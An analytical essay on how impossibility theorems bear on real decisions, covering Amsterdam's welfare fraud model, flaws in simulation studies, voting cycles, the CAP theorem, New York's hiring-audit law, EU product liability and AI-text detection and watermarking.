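Amsterdam had to make these choices for a system it used on real people. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications and selected those that seemed to deserve investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of incorrect applications and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the result. Lighthouse Reports published it in 2025 as part of an investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city ran the journalists'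 tests on its own data and gave them the totals.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant and no direct information about gender or ethnic background. An investigator could ask a selected applicant for bank statements or visit them at home. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, staff checked each flag before a full investigation, and another employee made the final decision.

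These are the figures for the original model. The last two rows follow from the others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
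| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 56% | 41% |

Three of these rows count the same mistakes with different denominators. By two of them the model was worse for non-Dutch applicants, and by the third, the false discovery rate, it was worse for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it saw it as a measure of efficiency rather than of the effect on vulnerable groups.

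To reduce the gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among those who had not, it did the reverse. Before the change, applicants with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. Afterwards, the two groups' false positive shares were nearly equal. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

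The city then used the reweighted model on all incoming applications for about three months in the summer of 2023. Now it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, while the chance that an investigation was warranted hardly changed. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives three reasons why officials ended the project: the bias, the lack of any advantage over human caseworkers, and growing political pressure. (Lighthouse's analysis dates the decision to shelve the pilot to November 2023, and its summary says the city shelved the whole project in the autumn of 2024.)

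### What the theorem explains about Amsterdam

The base rates explain much of the original gap in false positive rates. The odds that an application deserved investigation were 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants. By Chouldechova's identity, even if the model's false negative and false discovery rates had been equal across the two groups, its false positive rate would have been 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. The actual ratio was 1.70 because the differences in those two rates nearly cancelled out. The model flagged a larger share of the non-Dutch applications that deserved investigation, which raised the ratio, but its flags for non-Dutch applicants were also more often correct, which lowered it.

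Both groups can have equal false positive shares, the city's own measure, and equal false discovery rates at any base rates. If the model flagged 40 per cent of each group and 35 per cent of those flags were wrong, the false positive share would be 14 per cent for both, but the error rates would then have to differ.

Lighthouse Reports nevertheless compares the city's task to a game of whack-a-mole, and calls it mathematically guaranteed that reducing the gap in false positive rates will increase the gap in false discovery rates, flag rates or both. This is stronger than the theorem, which shows that certain gaps can't all be zero. A model with large gaps may have room to reduce several at once. Suppose the city had cancelled 22.5 per cent of the original model's flags for non-Dutch applicants, chosen at random:

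| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | Original model | After cancelling flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 18.5 points | 6.5 |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 6.3 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 8.1 |
| False negative rate | 14.8 points | 1.5 |

Four of the gaps shrink and none grows. This would be a poor policy because it treats applicants differently by nationality and misses cases that deserve investigation. But it shows that the larger gap in false discovery rates came from the reweighting the city used and was not mathematically necessary.

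The theorem doesn't explain the pilot's reversal either. Chouldechova's identity holds for any dataset, so it can't predict that a model nearly balanced on one set of applications would favour the opposite group on the next. Lighthouse Reports found it hard to tell why the model got worse. The applicants may have changed, the reweighting may have overfitted the earlier data, or some groups may have been too small for reliable figures.

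The excess of investigations has a more ordinary explanation. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people on welfare. A model trained on such data will flag too many people unless somebody adjusts its threshold, and Lighthouse Reports concludes that the pilot's threshold was too low. At the original model's error rates for Dutch applicants, 60 per cent of flags are correct when 47 per cent of applicants deserve investigation, but only 11 per cent would be correct if 7 per cent did.

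The base rates of 47 and 60 per cent are uncertain because they depend on which applications staff labelled as worth investigating, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers were quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, part of the 13-point difference would reflect their judgement rather than the applications, and the forced gap calculated from it would be too large. The theorem assumes the labels are correct, so an auditor has to check them separately, for example by having several caseworkers assess the same applications without seeing the applicant's nationality.

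## What simulation on synthetic cases adds to a proof

Some papers support a theorem with a simulation. A program generates thousands of artificial cases (synthetic instances), and the researcher reports that every one behaved as the theorem predicts. This is evidence for the theorem only if the program would have produced a different result had the theorem been false.

### The accountability paper's 3,000 systems

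Under the theorem in *The Accountability Horizon*, a system is ungovernable when Λ exceeds 1 − 1/C. Λ is the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a loop with people, and C is the size of the smallest such loop.

Tibebu ran three experiments on random systems. A program drew each AI agent's autonomy scores, linked people and agents at random, and calculated Λ, the threshold, and the deficit (the share of responsibility that nobody can carry).

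| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and AI agents | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 3 and 2 |
| Autonomy scores | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Mostly high, averaging 0.83 |
| What varied | Density of links: 30, 50 or 70 per cent | Weights for combining the four kinds of autonomy: 100 random sets per system | Smallest share that at least one agent must carry: from 1 to 50 per cent |
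| Result | In all 3,000 systems, no deficit below the threshold and a deficit above it | None of the 1,000 systems changed sides | 6.9 per cent of systems above the threshold at the lowest setting, 27.2 per cent at the highest |

The first experiment would have found no violations even if the theorem were false. It defines the deficit as 1 − C(1 − Λ), with negative results set to zero. In a loop of three, for example, a Λ of 0.6 gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which becomes zero. The deficit is positive exactly when C(1 − Λ) is less than 1, which is equivalent to Λ being above 1 − 1/C. The program therefore checked an inequality against a rearrangement of itself 3,000 times.

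A real test would calculate how well each agent can foresee each outcome, then search for shares of responsibility that satisfy all four axioms. As an earlier section showed, three agents who affect an outcome and each foresee it with 40 per cent probability can together bear all the responsibility for it, however autonomous they are. If that outcome is a patient's death, they can also bear all the responsibility for the patient's survival, because each foresees it with 60 per cent probability. The program didn't search for such systems, though finding one above the threshold would have refuted the theorem.

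The second experiment couldn't fail either. The weights combine the four kinds of autonomy into an overall index. Neither Λ nor the threshold uses that index, so changing the weights can't change them.

In the third experiment, the threshold is the lower of two numbers: 1 − 1/C, and 1 minus the smallest share that at least one agent must carry. Raising that share can only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged, so the number of systems above it was bound to rise or stay the same. With five members in total, no loop can have more than five, so 1 − 1/C is at most 0.8. The share was set to 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and the first four settings make the second number at least 0.8. Those four should therefore give the same percentage of systems above the threshold, but Tibebu describes a smooth increase.

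Tibebu presents the experiments in the abstract as confirming all the theoretical predictions, but writes more carefully in the main text that they verify "internal consistency" and "do not constitute empirical validation of the model's adequacy for real deployed systems". Experiments of this kind can reveal a programming mistake, such as a miscounted loop, but not a mistake in the proof, because the program assumes the proof's formulas are correct.

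### Where the percentages come from

The percentages in the third experiment, which run from 7 to 27, depend on the sampling distribution, the rule the researcher chose for how the program draws its cases. They therefore don't estimate what share of highly autonomous systems are ungovernable, though a regulator might read them that way.

The simplest case is a loop of two people and one AI agent, which has a threshold of 2/3. The agent's compound autonomy is its executive autonomy x times its epistemic autonomy y. Write t for the threshold, and suppose the program draws x and y independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The product can exceed t only if x does, and y must then exceed t/x, which happens with probability 1 − t/x. Adding this up over all values of x from t to 1 gives:

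Share above the threshold = 1 − t + t ln t

At t = 2/3 this is 6.3 per cent.

For the third experiment, Tibebu drew the scores from a distribution called Beta(5,1), in which the probability of a score below x is x⁵. High scores are therefore common. The same steps give:

Share above the threshold = 1 − t⁵(1 − 5 ln t)

At t = 2/3, the share of "ungovernable" systems is 60.1 per cent, almost ten times as high as before, although the theorem, the loop and the threshold are the same.

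Knowing the average autonomy of real agents wouldn't settle the matter, because the spread of the scores counts too:

| How the program chooses the two scores | Average score | Share above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 6.3% |
| Always exactly 1/2 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Beta(5,1) | 0.83 | 60.1% |
| Always exactly 5/6 | 0.83 | 100% |

The percentage also depends on how the scores are related. If agents that act independently also think independently, so that x and y are always equal, uniform sampling puts 18 per cent of cases above the threshold instead of 6.3. With two AI agents in the loop, both must exceed the threshold, which reduces 6.3 per cent to 0.4 and 60.1 per cent to 36. Generating a million cases instead of a thousand would give a more precise percentage, but only for the distribution the researcher chose.

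The two formulas also show that Tibebu's figures don't fit the described set-up. The third experiment has three people and two AI agents, which makes six person-agent pairs. If each possible link in each direction appears independently half the time, as is usual for such networks, 82 per cent of systems contain a pair linked in both directions. Such a pair is a loop of two, with a threshold of 0.5. Under Beta(5,1), the chance that a given AI agent exceeds 0.5 is 86 per cent, and the chance that both do is 74 per cent. At least about 61 per cent of systems should therefore be above the threshold at the lowest setting, but Tibebu reports 6.9 per cent.

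The first experiment has the opposite problem. At a link density of 70 per cent, nearly every system has a loop of two, and nearly every AI agent is in some loop with a person. All five agents must then exceed 0.5 for the system to be above the threshold. With uniform scores, each agent has a 15 per cent chance of exceeding 0.5, so all five do so in about one system in 12,000. A batch of 1,000 would probably contain no system above the threshold, yet Tibebu reports an average deficit of 0.28 for such systems at that density. The program must have drawn the systems, or calculated Λ, in a way the text doesn't describe.

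### Simulated and real elections

Voting theorists have worked on this problem the longest. Since the 1950s, they have tried to work out how often majority voting produces a cycle, as it did with Mishra's three outputs. Records of complete rankings were scarce, so they usually assumed an "impartial culture", in which every voter is equally likely to hold any ranking.

With three candidates and three voters, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of them (5.6 per cent) produce a cycle. As the number of voters grows, the share rises to 8.8 per cent. Textbooks came to cite this figure and others like it as a warning about majority rule.

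*The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) showed how misleading the warning was. In an impartial culture, which was the standard assumption, the population is evenly divided on every pair of candidates, so chance alone decides which candidate wins each comparison in a sample of voters. Suppose instead that 51 per cent of the population prefer A to B, 51 per cent prefer B to C and 51 per cent prefer A to C. In an election with 100,000 voters, chance typically shifts each result by less than 0.2 percentage points, so these majorities almost always survive and there is no cycle. Tsetlin and colleagues proved that, with three candidates and an unlimited number of voters, no population gives a higher probability of cycles than the impartial culture, unless its own majority preferences already form a cycle.

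They only conjecture that their theorem extends to more than three candidates, and it can fail for any fixed number of voters. For example, just over half of a population might rank the candidates A, B, C, while the rest divide equally between C, A, B and B, C, A. About three-quarters then prefer A to B, and about as many prefer B to C, but only just over half prefer A to C. In nearly half of all samples, C beats A, which completes a cycle.

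There is also more than one way to assume nothing about voters. Song (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle*, describes a variant called the impartial anonymous culture. It ignores who holds which ranking, and treats every possible set of totals as equally likely. A third version lets voters rank candidates as equal. Song also collected real preferences from German surveys in which people rated politicians from −5 to 5, and compared every possible group of three politicians in each survey. These are the results for groups of three:

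| Source of the preferences | Share with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Impartial culture, very many voters | 8.8% |
| Impartial anonymous culture, very many voters | 6.25% |
| All rankings equally likely, ties allowed, about a million voters | 5.6% |
| German politicians, 1,022 surveys from 1977 to 2019 | 0.11% |
| Films rated by Netflix users, three samples | 0.04% to 0.06% |

Song examined 181,579 groups of three politicians and found at most 206 cycles. Under the impartial culture, we would expect about 15,900. The same politician appears in many groups, so the groups are not independent evidence, but this overlap can't explain a difference this large.

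Direct evidence about elections came later. Song reports that Adrian Van Deemen found only 47 empirical studies, covering 265 elections, in a 2014 review and considered the practical importance of cycles still unsettled. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, have since examined 253 national elections in 59 countries. They used surveys in which more than 400,000 people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and converted each person's ratings into a ranking. They then looked for elections in which a cycle left no party or candidate able to beat every other.

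They found no cycles among 212 parliamentary elections and one among 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the survey to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Under the impartial culture assumption, 253 three-candidate elections would produce about 22 cycles. Many of these elections had more than three parties, which makes cycles more likely under that assumption.

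Barbaro and Kurella had to make assumptions too, for instance that people rank unrated parties below all the ones they rated. As a check, they replaced the missing ratings with typical ones, and cycles remained almost as rare. Their study covers voters choosing between parties and candidates, whom people often judge along a few political dimensions. To find out how often human feedback on a chatbot's answers forms cycles, a developer would have to count them in that feedback.

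Researchers still rely heavily on the impartial culture. In *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024) reviewed 163 papers with election experiments from three AI conference series. Of the papers in which voters rank candidates, 54.6 per cent used the impartial culture and 16.2 per cent used only that. Boehmer and colleagues accept it as a common baseline, because it has no parameters and so is the same in every paper, but they strongly encourage researchers to add other sources. They suggest choosing sources that cover as many kinds of election as possible, imitate real data for the problem being studied, or produce realistic elections in general.

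More realistic models also involve hidden choices. In the popular Mallows model, voters' rankings scatter around a central ranking, and a setting between 0 and 1 controls how widely. At a setting of 0.5, the average voter disagrees with the central ranking on about 30 per cent of pairs of candidates when there are three candidates, but only about 16 per cent when there are ten. A researcher who adds candidates without changing the setting therefore also makes the voters more alike, and may mistake the effect of greater agreement for an effect of having more candidates. Boehmer and colleagues describe a rescaled setting that avoids this.

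Like the impartial culture, the uniform autonomy scores in the accountability experiments are easy to generate and require no data about real systems. Tsetlin and colleagues proved in which direction the impartial culture is biased, but no comparable result exists for uniform autonomy scores, which could make the problem look rarer or more common than it is.

### Inference or experiment?

Barbaro and Kurella could have found 22 cycles or 100, and they could not have calculated the number in advance. Philosophers disagree about whether a simulation can teach us something in the same way.

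Claus Beisbart and John Norton argued in 2012 that Monte Carlo simulations, which rely on random draws, are inferences and not experiments. The result follows from the assumptions in the program, as it would in a calculation on paper. The random draws add no new source of knowledge, even if they come from a physical device such as dice. Suppose someone draws a million pairs of autonomy scores and finds that 6.3 per cent exceed the threshold. On this view, they have only approximated what the formula already implied.

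Wendy Parker had defended a different view in 2009, arguing that simulation studies are experiments in a straightforward sense, because the researcher intervenes on a physical system, the programmed computer, and observes how it behaves. This fits the experience of people who run large simulations. They can't follow millions of steps, so they have to wait for the result, and it often surprises them.

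Surprise doesn't settle the question, though, since the answer to a long multiplication can also surprise the person doing it. The two sides disagree about whether an experiment has to involve the kind of thing the conclusion is about. For Parker, the experiment is on a computer, so anyone who applies the result to a hospital must show that the computer and the hospital are alike in the relevant respects. Beisbart and Norton would ask for evidence that the program's assumptions are true of the hospital. In the accountability case, meeting either demand would require measurements of autonomy in real systems, which are missing. Tibebu names these measurements as the most productive next step.

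### What a computer can add

A simulation can refute a theorem that covers every case by finding one counterexample. It works best when the researcher deliberately looks for counterexamples, because random draws tend to miss exceptions at extreme values, such as the fairness case that Miconi's summary left out, in which a tool never flags anyone wrongly. A program that draws false positive rates at random between 0 and 1 could generate a million tools without finding this exception, because it will practically never draw exactly zero. A researcher who adds the extreme values by hand would find it almost at once.

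Simulations can also estimate the size of a conflict in cases too complicated for exact formulas. Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016), in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes via Ehrhart Theory, Computer Simulations*, studied how often a voting rule elects a candidate who would lose to every rival in a two-way contest. Suppose three people rank the candidates A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, B, A. If only first choices count, A wins with three votes, although four of the seven voters prefer B to A and four prefer C to A. Brandt and colleagues obtained exact results for this paradox with four candidates, then simulated elections with many more and also examined empirical data. Researchers can check a simulation program against the exact results before relying on it for larger cases.

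Simulation can also test what happens when a theorem's assumptions fail. Tsetlin and colleagues' proof assumes an unlimited number of voters, but a program can draw committees of 15 people from any population. For the accountability theorem, a useful simulation would let people outside the loop influence the outcome and calculate everyone's foresight directly. Its percentages would still depend on the sampling distribution, so a researcher should report them for several distributions and explain which resemble real systems.

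Finally, a computer can complete a proof if only finitely many cases remain and it checks them all. Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin did this for Arrow's theorem in 2009. They first proved by induction that if any rule met Arrow's conditions for larger numbers of voters and options, some rule would also meet them for two voters and three options. A computer then verified that no rule meets them in this smallest case.

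The smallest case can be worked through by hand. Each voter can submit any of six rankings, so there are 36 combinations, and a voting rule assigns a collective ranking to each. If the collective ranking can't contain ties, there are about 10²⁸ possible rules. Arrow's independence condition means that the rule can treat each pair of options separately, and his unanimity condition settles a pair whenever the voters agree. For each of the three pairs, the rule then only has to determine which option ranks higher when the first voter prefers one and the second prefers the other, and which ranks higher when their preferences are reversed. These six decisions have two possible answers each, which leaves 64 rules.

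One of these rules lets the first voter decide between A and B and lets the second voter decide the other two pairs. Suppose the first voter ranks the options A, B, C and the second ranks them B, C, A. The first voter puts A above B, both put B above C, and the second puts C above A, so the collective ranking is circular. Of the 64 rules, 62 fail this way for some combination of rankings. The other two copy the ranking of a single voter, so they violate the no-dictator condition.

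Checking all 64 rules proves the result for two voters and three options, and the induction extends it to every larger case. A random sample of the rules would not prove it, because the sample could miss a rule that satisfies every condition. A researcher who drew 64 times at random, with replacement, would have more than a one-in-three chance of never drawing a particular rule.

### A benchmark that refuted its author's claim

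*CANONIC* (Hadley, 2026), a useful contrast to the accountability experiments, sets rules for which AI-generated text may enter a collection of documents. Each folder must contain three standard files, name the folder whose rules it inherits and define every term it uses. Each claim must cite an entry in a permanent record. An earlier version of the work included the claim that these rules are complete, meaning that they keep out "AI slop", or fluent but unreliable text.

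The collection passed its own validator, but Hadley points out that this doesn't show that the rules keep out slop, just as compiling doesn't show that a program is correct. Hadley therefore built a benchmark that could contradict the claim. Three language models from different companies labelled texts as slop or legitimate from the prose alone, while a separate program applied the structural rules. The design did not force the two sets of verdicts to agree. On 480 synthetic texts, the correlation between them was −0.01, where zero means no relationship. The rules also admitted 98 per cent of 62 texts that a language model wrote to get past them. Hadley withdrew the completeness claim and now says only that the rules make the source of each claim traceable.

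The benchmark's numbers also depend on its sample. Hadley describes the 480 texts as balanced. If that means half the texts with proper citations are slop, and half of those without, a check that looks only for citations must have a correlation near zero with the labels. In ordinary writing, people who cite their sources may also be more reliable, so the same check could do better. The sample also mattered for a language model that judged the texts by their content. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.87 with the labels on general topics, but only 0.02 on a specialised subject it didn't know.

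The labels are also weak because they reflect how a text reads, not whether it is true. Hadley showed the three labelling models real abstracts from papers retracted for fraud, and the models classified none of them as slop. Withdrawing the completeness claim was still justified, because a claim that the rules exclude all slop is false if even one well-formatted fabrication gets through, whatever the mix of texts in the benchmark.

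## From a theorem to a governance decision

Once a theorem has passed the earlier checks, the remaining question is which requirement to relax. A useful first step is to find out whether any law or institution imposes the conflicting requirements, because often only one of them binds the person who has to decide. If a real conflict remains, someone with the authority to choose has to relax a requirement, record how far and why, and revisit the choice when the facts change. Database engineers have faced this kind of decision because of a theorem in their own field, which many of them misread at first.

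### How engineers learned to read the CAP theorem

Many databases keep copies of their data on several computers. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no such database can guarantee three properties at once, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it in 2002:

- Consistency: every request sees the latest data, as if there were only one copy.
- Availability: every working computer eventually answers every request.
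- Partition tolerance: the database keeps its guarantees even if the network stops carrying messages between some of the computers.

Suppose a bank keeps copies of an account in London and Leeds, both showing £100. The link between them fails, and the customer withdraws £100 in London. Someone then asks the Leeds computer for the balance. If it answers "£100", consistency fails. If it waits for an update from London, it may never answer, and availability fails.

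Engineers shortened this to "pick two out of three", and supporters of new kinds of database used the slogan to argue for giving up consistency. Brewer (2012), in *CAP Twelve Years Later*, called the slogan misleading, because the theorem forces a choice between consistency and availability only while the network is split. If the link is down 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year, the bank can have both the rest of the time. The choice can also differ from one operation to the next. In Brewer's example, a cash machine that loses contact with its bank can keep paying out up to a limit, such as $200, and the bank can sort out any overdrawn accounts once the connection returns.

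Martin Kleppmann's *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) examines the theorem's definitions. In the proof, a database that takes a week to answer still counts as available, though customers would not normally call it that. Many useful databases are neither consistent nor available in the theorem's sense. In one common design, a main computer accepts all changes and passes them on to the copies. Users cut off from the main computer can't make changes, so the database isn't available. It isn't consistent because a copy may return slightly old data. Kleppmann therefore advised engineers to drop the two-out-of-three labels and describe how network delays affect each operation.

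### Impossibility results as design rules

Dongxin Guo's thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* counts the CAP theorem among its precedents and draws a general lesson: "Every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule." Guo defines the kind of result that qualifies by three conditions:

- The designer can calculate the boundary from facts about the system.
- Crossing the boundary lowers some measure of performance by a known amount.
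- Staying within it leads to a constructive rule about what to do.

The fairness theorem, another of Guo's precedents, meets the first two. A court can find the base rates in its records, and an earlier section gave a formula for the smallest average gap that a calibrated score must have. But the court can't decide from the theorem alone whether to accept that gap or give up calibration. Similarly, Brewer's $200 limit came from knowing what a bank can afford to lose, not from the CAP theorem.

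Rice's theorem, also on Guo's list, fits worse. It rules out every general procedure for checking the properties it covers, including procedures that run the program, so it doesn't support Guo's claim that engineers must check these properties by running the program instead of analysing its text. A test run may still be useful evidence, but it shows only what the program did on one input.

Guo's main example has an actual number in it. It concerns the number of reasoning steps after which a language model's accuracy collapses, which Guo puts at between 19 and 31 for twelve models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The design rule is to let the model reason alone up to that depth, to add redundant checks up to twice the depth, and to hand longer problems to an outside tool. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the boundary is:

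2.74 × ln 32 × √(ln 4,096) = 27.4 steps

The proof gives only an upper limit, not this formula. The limit grows in proportion to the number of layers, and its constant is unspecified. Doubling the layers doubles this limit but raises the fitted boundary by only 20 per cent. The figure of 2.74 comes from fitting a curve to measurements, so a designer with a different model should measure again.

Another of Guo's examples shows why measurement matters even with a formula. In a 12-step chain of legal reasoning with a 3 per cent chance of error per step, the chain goes wrong about 31 per cent of the time. Redundant checks should reduce this to 3.2 per cent if errors are independent, but the measured figure was about 4.7 per cent because the errors were correlated. Separate rules also don't necessarily combine. Of the six pairings between Guo's four areas of research, one has a proved combination,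 one has an obstruction and four are open.

Guo's three conditions are good questions to ask about a theorem. But the slogan is not true of every limit, because many limits don't provide the constructive rule, which must come from elsewhere. In governance, the first place to look for that rule is the law.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules. According to its notice adopting them (DCWP, 2023), an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The rules took effect on 5 July 2023 (DCWP, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, 2023).

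The auditor calculates the selection rate, which is the share of applicants selected, for each category of sex and of race or ethnicity. Dividing each rate by the highest category's rate gives the impact ratio. In a worked example in the rules, which American Legal Publishing reproduces, the tool selects 44 of the 98 people (44.9 per cent) in one category of applicants of two or more races. Their impact ratio is 0.860, so the highest selection rate must have been about 52 per cent.

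An auditor can calculate these ratios knowing only who applied and who was selected. Calibration and error rates also depend on an outcome, such as who would have done the job well, which the law doesn't require. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates therefore doesn't arise under Local Law 144, and an employer can't cite the theorem as a reason for not complying. The law requires the employer to publish the ratios but sets no minimum, so it doesn't require equal selection rates either. An employer who decides to equalise selection rates and keep scores calibrated will face a conflict that results from the employer's own choice.

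Avoiding the theorem doesn't make the audit informative. A tool that selected applicants at random would tend to have impact ratios near 1. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) criticizes hiring-software vendors for advertising their bias audits when, as far as Narayanan knows, they have never opened their products to independent tests of whether the products predict job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

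The ratios have statistical weaknesses too. With only 98 applicants, chance could move a selection rate of 44.9 per cent by about ten points in either direction, so the ratio of 0.860 is compatible with anything from about 0.67 to 1.05. The worked example also leaves out 250 people whose sex, race or ethnicity was unknown. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the shares of each category that score above the median of the whole sample. If 52 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of another, equally large group do so, the impact ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, it might interview 14 per cent of the first group and 6 per cent of the second, a ratio of 0.43.

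In late 2026 the city was preparing to enforce its laws more firmly. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes Local Law 144 as the first of its kind in the country. In The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), DCWP's commissioner, Sam Levine, emphasises enforcing existing laws against technology companies. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells clients to expect more aggressive action from the department, which has more money and staff than before. An employer with a missing audit therefore faces a greater risk than it did a year earlier, whatever the fairness theorems imply.

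### The EU's new product liability rules

The accountability theorem depends on two rules: nobody's share of responsibility may exceed their foresight of the harm, and the shares must add up to the whole. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) contains neither rule. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products that reached the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive.

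The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In technically difficult cases, a court may presume the defect or the causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale.

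Suppose a defect in a diagnostic system causes €80,000 of harm to a patient, and the manufacturer had estimated the chance of such a failure at 2 per cent. The manufacturer owes the full €80,000. If the maker of a defective component is also liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either of them. Under the theorem's cap, however, the manufacturer could bear at most 2 per cent of the responsibility.

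Foresight matters under the directive, but never as a cap on liability. Courts consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. A manufacturer may also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence is all or nothing, and it depends on that available knowledge, not on the manufacturer's own probability estimate. When it succeeds, the patient may get nothing under the directive, so the law doesn't guarantee that somebody bears the whole loss either. Member states can exclude the defence for some kinds of product, and a legislature worried about uncompensated victims would do better to consider that option than the theorem.

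The directive only entitles individuals to compensation for harms such as injury and property damage. It leaves professional discipline, criminal liability and most negligence claims to national law. Anyone who argues that AI has created a responsibility gap should say which of these areas it is in.

### Marking AI output and detecting it

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost, the type of content and the state of the art. Under the Act's original timetable, the article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extra time for generators already on the market by then, so a later date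 may apply to those systems.

A theorem about detection seems to threaten this duty. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proved a limit on how well any detector can tell AI text from human text. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference, across all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text is in the set and the probability that a human text is. Suppose 60 per cent of AI texts and 40 per cent of human texts have some feature, and no other test separates the two kinds of text better. TV is then 0.2.

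The theorem measures detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The proof is short:

1. If a detector flags a share x of human texts, it can flag at most x + TV of AI texts, by the definition of TV, and it can't flag more than all of them.
2. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of AI texts flagged against the share of human texts flagged, as the detector becomes less strict.
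3. The area under the highest curve that step 1 allows is 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.68. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human texts can then catch at most 21 per cent of AI texts, so a teacher shouldn't rely on it to judge a single essay.

The theorem covers a decision based on one sample. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that detection becomes much easier with many samples from the same source. In the example above, about 120 of 200 independent AI texts would have the feature, compared with about 80 of 200 human texts. A detector can therefore label the source as AI if more than 100 texts have the feature. By a standard inequality, the chance of mistaking AI for human, or human for AI, is at most e^(−n × TV²/2),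 where n is the number of samples. For 200 samples and a TV of 0.2, this bound is e⁻⁴, or 1.8 per cent.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC from one sample | Samples that bring both error rates under 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 3,130 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 32 |

Both results are correct, and which one applies depends on the evidence. A platform looking at 200 posts from one automated account is in a much better position than the teacher. But the samples must be independent and come from one source, and the sentences in a single essay are not independent. Somebody also has to find the feature that separates the two kinds of text, because neither theorem identifies it.

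Article 50 changes the problem because the detection bound takes the difference between human and AI text as given, whereas a provider that marks its output deliberately increases it. For example, a generator could use a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half at each word and choose from the favoured half 70 per cent of the time. Human writers, who don't know the key, would choose from that half about 50 per cent of the time. A detector with the key could count the favoured words, which would average about 140 in 200 words of marked text and 100 in 200 words of human text. If the choices are independent, the same inequality puts both error rates under 2 per cent for a single text. With only 20 words and a threshold of 12, the detector would wrongly flag 25 per cent of human texts and miss 11 per cent of marked ones.

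A provider therefore can't cite the detection bound as a reason not to mark its output. The wording about feasibility limits how well the marking has to work, and what is feasible differs between a long report and a one-line reply. A regulator could ask providers to report error rates separately by text length and by medium. The absence of a mark proves little about a text's origin, since a person or a system that doesn't mark its output may have written it.

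### Changing the decision instead of the score

The conflict does sometimes apply, for instance to a court that must use risk scores and cares about both calibration and error rates. Several writers on the fairness theorems think such a court should consider more than the score.

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the theorems trouble us because of conditions outside the algorithm: social conditions have given the groups different base rates, and the authorities punish people with high scores. Even a perfect predictor, which would satisfy every criterion in the conflict, would detain a larger share of black defendants if they reoffended at a higher rate. Green would not call that just, since it punishes people for conditions that discrimination helped to create.

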